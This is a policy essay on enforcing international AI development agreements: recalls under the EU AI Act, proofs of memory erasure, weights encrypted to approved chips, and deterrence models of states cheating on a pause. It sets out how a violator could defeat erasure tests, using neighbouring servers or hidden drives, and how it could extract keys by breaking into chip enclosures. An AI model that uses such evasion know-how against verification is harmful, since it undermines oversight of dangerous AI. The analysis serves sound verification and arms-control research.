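The European Union can go further against companies in some respects. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

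The Act's list of measures doesn't include deleting the weights. A recall takes the model away from customers but leaves the weights with the developer. Compliance with a recall is easier to check than deletion, because officials can see whether a company still offers a model in Europe. But a recall would have little effect on a violator that never meant to sell the model. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

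### Proofs of erasure

If the violator agrees to wipe its machines, a *proof of erasure* can give other governments evidence that a particular device has been wiped. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything else to store it. If 100 gigabytes of a model were still in memory, the device would have no room for 100 gigabytes of the random data and couldn't return them.

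The inspector can save time by requesting small pieces from random positions. If old data still occupy a fraction *f* of the memory, the device passes *k* requests with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The smallest version of Mistral Large 4 would take up 15% of the memory of eight B200 chips, so the chance of hiding it through 100 requests is about one in 14 million. A remnant filling only 1% of the memory would escape detection in 100 requests 37% of the time, but 1,000 requests would almost certainly expose it.

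Filling those eight chips over a 10-gigabit link takes about 20 minutes, and inspectors could fill many servers at once. They could instead send a short recipe for generating the data, which would be faster, but the device could then discard the data and regenerate them when asked. *Proofs of space* address a similar problem, letting cloud servers show that they have set aside storage. According to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), the current versions don't suit erasure because a device needs memory proportional to *m* log *m* to prove that it has filled an amount *m*. The proof therefore leaves much of the memory unaccounted for.

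Researchers developed proofs of erasure mainly to remove malware from cheap connected devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first systematic measurements on real devices. The methods were practical, though they took several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting. An AI data centre differs from these devices in having far more memory and an owner who may be trying to cheat.

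The most serious difficulty is that a server could get outside help during the test. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that these methods of checking erasure commonly assume it gets none. In a data centre, a neighbouring server could store the random data and supply the answers. If inspectors tested one server at a time, the owner could also move the weights to a server they had already tested. The inspectors would have to disconnect each machine or test them all together.

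Another option is to time the replies, as a method called SPEED does to check that the device answering is nearby. But a signal takes only about 67 nanoseconds to travel to a rack ten metres away and back, so the timing would have to be extremely precise. SPEED also performs the check in a trusted part of the device's memory, which nobody should rely on if the machine has been tampered with.

Inspectors can clear a chip's working memory by switching off the machine, but a flash drive keeps its contents without power. It also has spare blocks that the computer can't normally reach, where old data may remain after the owner overwrites a file. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that the most reliable check is to read every physical block, but that this takes far too much time and money. Under an agreement, it would be simpler to shred the drives, which cost little compared with the chips.

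Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the devices the inspectors have in front of them. It can't show whether the violator removed a drive before they arrived, and as explained earlier, no other test can rule that out. Erasure is still useful if the violator is to get its data centre back. Inspectors could certify that the machines were empty, then watch what the violator loaded onto them. Any hidden copy would remain, but the violator couldn't run thousands of copies in the data centre without somebody noticing.

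### Weights that run only on approved chips

Encryption could make a stolen or hidden weights file useless wherever it was, provided the weights were protected from the start of training. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the flexHEG design, proposes encrypting weights so that only governed chips, or only particular ones, can use them.

The guarantee processor can encrypt the weights whenever they leave the enclosure for a storage drive or another chip, and the key stays inside. Before sharing the key with another chip, the processor would presumably check a signed statement that the chip was genuine and followed the current rules. The owner could make any number of copies of the encrypted file, but each would need an approved chip to run. If somebody opened the enclosure, the tamper response would delete the key.

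This would protect a lawfully trained model against thieves. It could also restrain an owner that followed the rules during training but broke them later, because the chips could require a current licence to decrypt the weights. Hidden copies would then matter much less. Petrie and colleagues argue that rules built into the chip are especially valuable when a violation could do irreversible harm or leave nobody able to punish the violator.

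The protection probably fails if the violator defeated the controls before training, which is the case that inspections are meant to catch. Nothing would have forced the chips to encrypt the weights, so the weights would have left the enclosure as an ordinary file. Any chip with enough memory can run that file, including older chips that were never governed. Encrypting the file after the violation wouldn't help, since the violator could keep an unencrypted copy.

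A violator might instead train by the rules and break into chips afterwards to get the key. One success is enough, because the same key unlocks every copy. Suppose the enclosure deletes its key in 99% of break-ins. A violator that broke into 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of getting the key at least once. At $40,000 each, those chips would cost $12 million. If each of eight chips held the key to a different eighth of the weights, the violator would need a success for each part, which would take about 800 break-ins on average and cost $32 million. That is still less than 1% of the value of a fleet of 100,000 chips.

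Inspectors who sampled one chip in a hundred would probably find at least one of the 300 opened chips, but they might not find one until weeks after the violator had extracted the key. Nobody can take back a key or a model once the violator has it.

Governed chips could also refuse to run weights that lacked an approved signature. A forbidden model would then run only on ungoverned chips and on chips whose controls the violator had defeated. This limit would be weak at first, because nearly all of today's chips are ungoverned, but it would strengthen as those chips wore out, if new ones had secure enclosures. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a demonstration unit from ordinary parts for less than $5,000. The unit was not meant to meet all their security requirements.

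### The responses compared

The speeds below start from the decision to act, so they leave out confirmation and deliberation. The escalation risks are rough judgements.

| Response | Speed | Chips removed | Weights removed | Escalation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure from a company at home | Hours to days | All at the site | Copies at the site | Low |
| Seizure in a host country | Days, if the host agrees | All at the site | Copies at the site, but not those in the violator's own country | Low to moderate |
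| Seizure from a major power | Impractical without a war | Those in captured sites | Copies in captured sites | Extreme |
| Cyber sabotage | Hours if the attacker already has access, otherwise perhaps months | Usually a minority | Few, though it may corrupt a model still in training | Moderate |
| Military strike | Minutes to hours once forces are ready | Most at the sites hit, for months or permanently | Copies at the sites hit | Very high |
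| Order to delete | Weeks to months | None | Those the owner chooses to delete | Low |
| EU withdrawal or recall | Probably weeks to months | None | None, but customers lose access | Low |
| Proof of erasure | Minutes to hours per device, if the owner cooperates | None | All on the tested devices | Low |
| Encryption to approved chips | Immediate, if in place before training | None | None, but copies are unusable on other chips unless the violator has defeated the controls | Low |

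## Can penalties deter cheating if the weights cannot be taken back?

Even if governments can't recover the weights after a violation, they may still be able to prevent it by convincing a state beforehand that the penalties will outweigh whatever it expects to keep.

### Restoring the balance and going further

Writing about a proposed ban on nuclear tests, Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In a January 1961 article, which Roberts quotes, he added that even near-certain detection would not deter a violator that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

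Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would restrain cautious states more than adventurous ones, and would probably not work without military measures. He divided military measures into two kinds. *Restorative* measures recreate the military situation that would have existed without the agreement. For example, if one side secretly tests bombs, the other resumes testing. *Punitive* measures go further, because the injured state takes the violation as a sign of hostile intent. It gives up restraint more widely and builds up its forces to deter the attack it now fears.

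Cheating is still worth trying if the only response is restoration. An undetected violator gains an advantage, while a detected one ends up about where it would have been without the agreement. Iklé described this bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures make it a worse bet, but they require what he called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which must spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race.

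Even restoring the balance may be unattractive when the banned technology is dangerous to its owner. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to respond to Russian violations of the biological weapons ban by rebuilding the arsenal it had given up in 1969. A government that banned a class of AI models because they might escape everyone's control would be in a similar position, since it would have to train such a model itself to restore the balance.

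Iklé's bet also leaves out the value of the agreement. A state that benefits from mutual restraint loses that benefit when the other side resumes, so restoration alone can hurt it. Whether it hurts enough to deter cheating depends on how much better the agreement is for that state than an open race.

### An agreement with a deadline

Gan quantifies this comparison for a leading country and a follower six months behind it, both of which pause the development of more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must find out and restart before the follower catches up. Catching up takes the follower 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year later, and 5.74 months if it starts two years later. The time shrinks even though the capability gap stays the same, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause and a follower that cheats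 later has more computing power.

Each country faces four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and nobody responds in time (*T*) | 3.2 |
| Both comply (*C*) | 2.5 |
| Both race (*R*) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances (*S*) | 0.6 |

To get these values, Gan assigns 1 to survival and another 4 to strategic control, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Gan then subtracts the costs of developing AI or of waiting.

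If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts and both countries race. A cheat therefore risks falling from 2.5 to 1.0 in order to gain 0.7. The chance of timely detection has to be at least

(*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R*) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%

Restoration is enough here because the agreement is worth much more to both countries than a race. If compliance were worth only 1.5, deterrence would require a 77% chance of detection. If it were worth no more than a race, only certain detection would deter cheating, which is the situation Iklé feared.

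The 32% probability is only enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from cooperating. At Gan's baseline cost, the best monitoring they will pay for takes an average of 18 months to find a continuing violation. This deters cheating as long as the leader has at least 6.89 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than cooperation is worth.

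When rivals are closer in computing power, the follower can catch up sooner. At the baseline cost of monitoring, a leader could not sustain an agreement with a follower that matched its computing power, because the follower would need only 4.4 months to catch up. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would require a catch-up time of at least 3.45 months, so this one could begin.

### Each month of delay shortens the agreement

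The 18.9-month figure assumes that the leader restarts as soon as it learns of the violation. If it needs time to confirm the finding, decide and act, the follower's catch-up time must be at least 6.89 months plus that delay. In the table below, the dates for delays of zero, one and two months are Gan's, and the others are estimates from Gan's catch-up times.

| Delay before the leader restarts | Catch-up time needed | Cooperation holds until |
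|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| 1 month | 7.89 months | Month 14.8 |
| 51 days, as in the worked example | 8.57 months | About month 12 |
| 2 months | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
| 3 months | 9.89 months | About month 7 |
| More than 5.1 months | More than 12 months | Never |

Each of the first three months of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. If the delay is longer than about five months, the agreement can't hold even at the start, and governments took much longer than that in most of the nuclear cases described earlier. Those cases may overstate the likely delay, because many of the delays came from seeking other governments' support, such as a vote in the Security Council, which a country doesn't need if it only wants to restart its own research.

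Cheaper monitoring can make up for some of the delay. At half the baseline cost, cooperation holds until month 25.4 even if the leader takes two months to restart. But no amount of monitoring helps if the leader takes longer to respond than the follower takes to catch up.

The deadline may be too strict, because Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen position. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is decisive, for instance because the follower can use it to do lasting damage before the leader recovers.

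### Adding what the violator keeps

Gan assumes that a timely restart puts the violator back in an even race, with no advantage from having cheated. The model also leaves out punishment after a successful breakout. Neither assumption fits a violator that keeps its weights and may face penalties later.

Both can be relaxed by changing what a caught violator receives. The calculation below extends Gan's model and does not appear in the paper. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) had already taken the same general approach, combining the probability of detection with the value of evasion to the evader.

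Let *q* be the chance that other governments detect the violation and respond in time, *k* the retained share and *P* the penalty. A violator that escapes detection gets *T*. One that doesn't gets the value of the race, plus the share of its gain that it keeps, minus the penalty:

*R* + *k*(*T* − *R*) − *P*

Cheating is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*T* + *q*[*R* + *k*(*T* − *R*) − *P*] on average. Compliance is at least as good when

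*q*[(1 − *k*)(*T* − *R*) + *P*] ≥ *T* − *C*

With Gan's values, the right-hand side is 0.7 and *T* − *R* is 2.2. The results are:

| Retained share | Detection needed with no penalty | Penalty needed at 90% detection | Penalty needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | None | None |
| 10% | 35% | None | None |
| 25% | 42% | None | None |
| 50% | 64% | None | 0.30 |
| 75% | Impossible | 0.23 | 0.85 |
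| 100% | Impossible | 0.78 | 1.40 |

If the violator's retained share is above about 68%, even certain detection does not deter cheating without a penalty. The violator knows it will be caught, but what it keeps is still worth more than complying.

How much a state gains from keeping the weights depends on why it wants the model. If governments can take away 99% of the state's chips, it keeps perhaps 1% of the gain from work that needs many copies and 10% of the gain from AI research. A detection probability of about a third is then enough to deter cheating. If the state needs only one copy, it keeps 100% of the gain, and deterrence depends entirely on the penalty.

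The penalties are in the same arbitrary units as Gan's other values, in which a country loses 0.8 by racing to the end. If the violator keeps everything and the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty must be about as large as that entire loss to deter cheating. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be almost twice that.

High detection rates also cost more than the countries in Gan's example would pay. With an immediate restart, the most monitoring they would buy gives a 49% chance of timely detection at the start of the pause, 38% after a year and 33% after 18 months. Without penalties, monitoring at the start deters only a state that expects to keep less than about 35% of its gain if caught. That limit falls to about 16% after a year and 2% after 18 months. A response lag of 51 days lowers the starting limit to 27%.

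Unlike a restart, a penalty doesn't have to come before the follower catches up. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause has a 32% chance of finding a violation within 12 months and a 68% chance within 36 months. The later findings wouldn't help a restart but could still lead to a penalty. Inspections that come too late to stop a training run can therefore help deter cheating, provided the violator isn't too powerful to punish by then.

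Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose the violator keeps everything, inspectors catch 90% of violators, and governments wrongly punish 10% of honest states. The mistaken penalties raise the penalty needed to deter cheating from 0.78 to 0.88, and they give honest states a good reason not to join.

### Making compliance worth more

Governments can also deter cheating by making the agreement more valuable. Gan considers a version in which both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it. This lowers the chance of catastrophe while both comply, and raises the value of compliance from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cooperation then holds until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

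The same change helps against a violator that keeps its weights. At a retained share of 50%, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating without a penalty falls from 64% to 55%. Governments can also stop providing benefits that arrive gradually, such as shared research or access to chips, without taking anything from the violator. But a state that has finished a better model of its own may no longer want those benefits.

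### Whether winning is worth the risk

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, use a simpler model with no restart date or monitoring cost. They set the value of a stable agreement at 1 and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. The agreement is stable when

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first state to cheat eventually wins.

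In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement is then stable as long as the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. They think this is achievable. They argue that if other states detect the violation quickly, both sides start racing at about the same time, so the cheater's chance stays close to 50%.

The 50% figure holds only if detection is quick, other states respond quickly, and the violator does not keep much of a lead. A violator that has an extra 51 days to train and then keeps the weights has better than even odds, though nobody can say how much better.

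The result also depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74% to 56%. Above about 2.2, cheating is worthwhile even at 50-50 odds, so the fastest possible response would not deter it. Aarne and Petrie say a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between that view and the view that states mostly want to keep what they have.

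The 10% chance of catastrophe is slightly better supported. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double that figure because the survey question didn't assume an uncontrolled race and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a war between great powers.

A high enough risk of catastrophe makes cheating irrational whatever the odds of winning. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/*W*, where *W* is the value of winning, but their own condition implies 1 − 1/*W*. When *W* is 1.5, the threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so the agreement is more robust than they suggest.

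Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe, by contrast, makes the 74% limit too high, as they acknowledge, because most states would rather lose to a rival than have AI destroy everyone. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit would fall to about 68%.

The model also applies to the decision to join the agreement. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning the race would value racing at 1.08, slightly more than joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make up the difference.

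### Locked chips slow the honest side

The honest side can respond faster under a verification-based agreement on governed chips, because it can abandon the limits at once. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, it must first unlock its own chips.

The violator may have spent years developing a way to unlock chips, while the honest side is only starting. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the first side to cheat would usually have a better chance of winning under a rule-enforcing agreement, which makes cheating more tempting.

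Gan's figures suggest that if unlocking the chips took three months, cooperation would hold only until about month 7, instead of month 18.9 with an immediate restart. If unlocking took six months, the agreement could not hold at all.

This comparison assumes that the violator can cheat equally fast under both agreements, which may be wrong. If technicians have to open every enclosure by hand, the violator also gains computing power slowly, and the honest side has more time to catch up. The rule-enforcing agreement is most dangerous when the violator finds a software flaw that unlocks all its chips at once.

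Under a verification-based agreement, both sides hold large numbers of unrestricted chips, so one violation can start a sudden race in which neither side takes much care. Aarne and Petrie observe that fear of this outcome might help keep the agreement stable.

Restrictions built into every chip let governments remotely disable the violator's untampered chips, but they also limit the honest states' chips. The parties could prepare an update in advance that lifts the restrictions for honest states once an agreed body certifies a violation. That would remove most of the delay. But anyone who stole the update or obtained a false certificate could end the agreement for everyone.

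### Whether anyone would impose the penalty

A penalty deters only to the extent that the violator expects it. If a state thinks governments carry out one threat in four, the threatened penalty has to be four times as large. With full retention and 90% detection, the required penalty would rise from 0.78 to about 3.1, almost the whole value of undetected cheating.

Past arms control violations give potential violators some reason to doubt threatened penalties. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) covers German rearmament after the First World War, an illegal Soviet radar, Iraq's unconventional weapons and North Korea's nuclear programme. The threat of a response prevented none of these violations, and only the radar case ended peacefully. In the other three, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping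 it. Koch and colleagues think this imbalance may matter more than anything else.

The study covers only cases in which deterrence had already failed, so it can't show how often deterrence works. The study acknowledges this but argues that arms control agreements that nobody ever violated are rare.

In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty on missile defence allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet leaders had apparently expected to be caught and thought they could tolerate the American reaction. Washington insisted on complete dismantlement for more than six years, until Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989. Koch and colleagues doubt that the Soviet Union would have given in without the change of leadership. The delay was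 tolerable partly because dismantling the radar removed the problem. Six years of pressure on an AI violator might produce a promise to delete the weights, but nobody could check that the promise had been kept.

*Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (Trachtenberg, 2026) cites the same radar as evidence that exposing a violation does nothing by itself. Russia's banned cruise missile is a second example. The Obama and Trump administrations both told Russia that they knew about the missile, but Russia denied the violation and kept deploying it. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

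The third example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The United States published unusually detailed intelligence beforehand and threatened "swift" and "severe" sanctions, but Russia invaded anyway. Trachtenberg argues that the first sanctions were slower and weaker than promised. Critics of the Biden administration had argued that imposing harsh sanctions before the invasion would deter Russia more effectively. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that a state that has already been punished "might as well just go ahead". Nobody can test which side was right. For AI, the spokesman's argument supports holding back the heaviest penalties until governments have confirmed a violation, though milder measures may have to start sooner.

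Both works come from the US-based National Institute for Public Policy, and Trachtenberg is a strong sceptic of arms control. Their examples still support Iklé's basic point, because in each case the violator either expected to be caught or kept cheating after being caught.

Threats of punishment are less credible when the weights can't be taken back. A threat can prevent a violation, but once the violation has happened, carrying out the threat loses the enforcer money or makes it less secure, and doesn't recover the model. The main remaining benefit of punishment is to warn future violators, which an enforcer may value less than good relations with a newly powerful state.

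### When the threatened response is itself dangerous

Gan explicitly requires the threat to restart to be credible. The leader restarts only if racing is worth more to it than waiting. In the example, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, which is a fairly small margin. If the violator's retained lead reduced the value of racing to below 0.6, the leader would prefer to wait, and its threat to restart would no longer deter anyone.

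A high risk of catastrophe can have the same effect. Gan's four values are based on lower chances of catastrophe than those in the simulation of AI progress, where two countries that race from the start have an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% if both comply throughout a 36-month pause. With the simulation's figures, the leader would rather let the follower advance alone than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

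The threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. If an unrestrained programme would have a 25% chance of catastrophe, instead of the 75% Gan normally assumes, the threat is credible from the first day. But cooperation is then worth so little that it holds for only a tenth of a month at the baseline monitoring cost.

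Aarne and Petrie reach the opposite conclusion about high risks, because in their model a greater chance of catastrophe always makes an agreement more stable. The conclusions differ because Aarne and Petrie assume that the injured state automatically abandons the agreement after a violation. They also count losing as being as bad as a catastrophe, so that state has nothing to lose by racing. Gan asks whether it would want to race. If the injured state would rather accept defeat than risk everyone's survival, the violator can exploit its caution.

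Other penalties avoid this difficulty because they don't require the enforcer to build dangerous AI. Refusing to sell chips to the violator is probably the most promising, since suppliers have stopped deliveries within weeks in the past. It would punish the violator and also limit how many copies of the model it could run in future. But a state with a large stock of chips could do without new ones for some time.

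### States that don't calculate like this

Gan's exact percentages mean little outside the model, because the payoffs are illustrative and, as Gan states, no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. A small change in the payoffs can greatly change the result. If the leader expected 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. The direction of the effects is more reliable than the dates, since a higher retained share or a slower response makes cheating more attractive under almost any values.

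Both models also assume that governments are neutral about risk, so a gamble worth 2.5 on average is as good as a certain 2.5. Iklé's distinction between cautious and adventurous violators suggests otherwise. A cautious government might comply even when the chance of detection is well below 32%, while a leader who expects to lose power anyway might cheat even when it is much higher.

There may also be no single person who weighs all the costs. Iklé largely treated governments as single actors in 1961, but Roberts notes that analysts no longer do. In Germany during the 1920s, according to Koch and colleagues, the armed forces were determined to evade the Versailles Treaty, while elected politicians either sympathised with them or were too weak to stop them. A national AI laboratory or a security service might similarly break an agreement that the head of government wanted to keep. Penalties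 on the whole country would then fall mainly on people who had no part in the decision.

Governments can aim some penalties at particular companies or people rather than a whole country. Roberts mentions sanctions on companies involved in illicit weapons work, and an AI agreement could penalise the developer, its suppliers and the officials responsible. This might deter people whom a national penalty would hardly affect, though a government that had ordered the violation could compensate them.

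A state must also believe that it will escape the penalty if it complies. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies found that virtually all of the country's banned weapons were already gone. Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared stocks soon after the 1991 war, but had concealed so much that inspectors could not confirm the destruction. A government could not prove that it had deleted a forbidden model either, so if it expects the penalty to continue anyway, it has little reason to delete the model.
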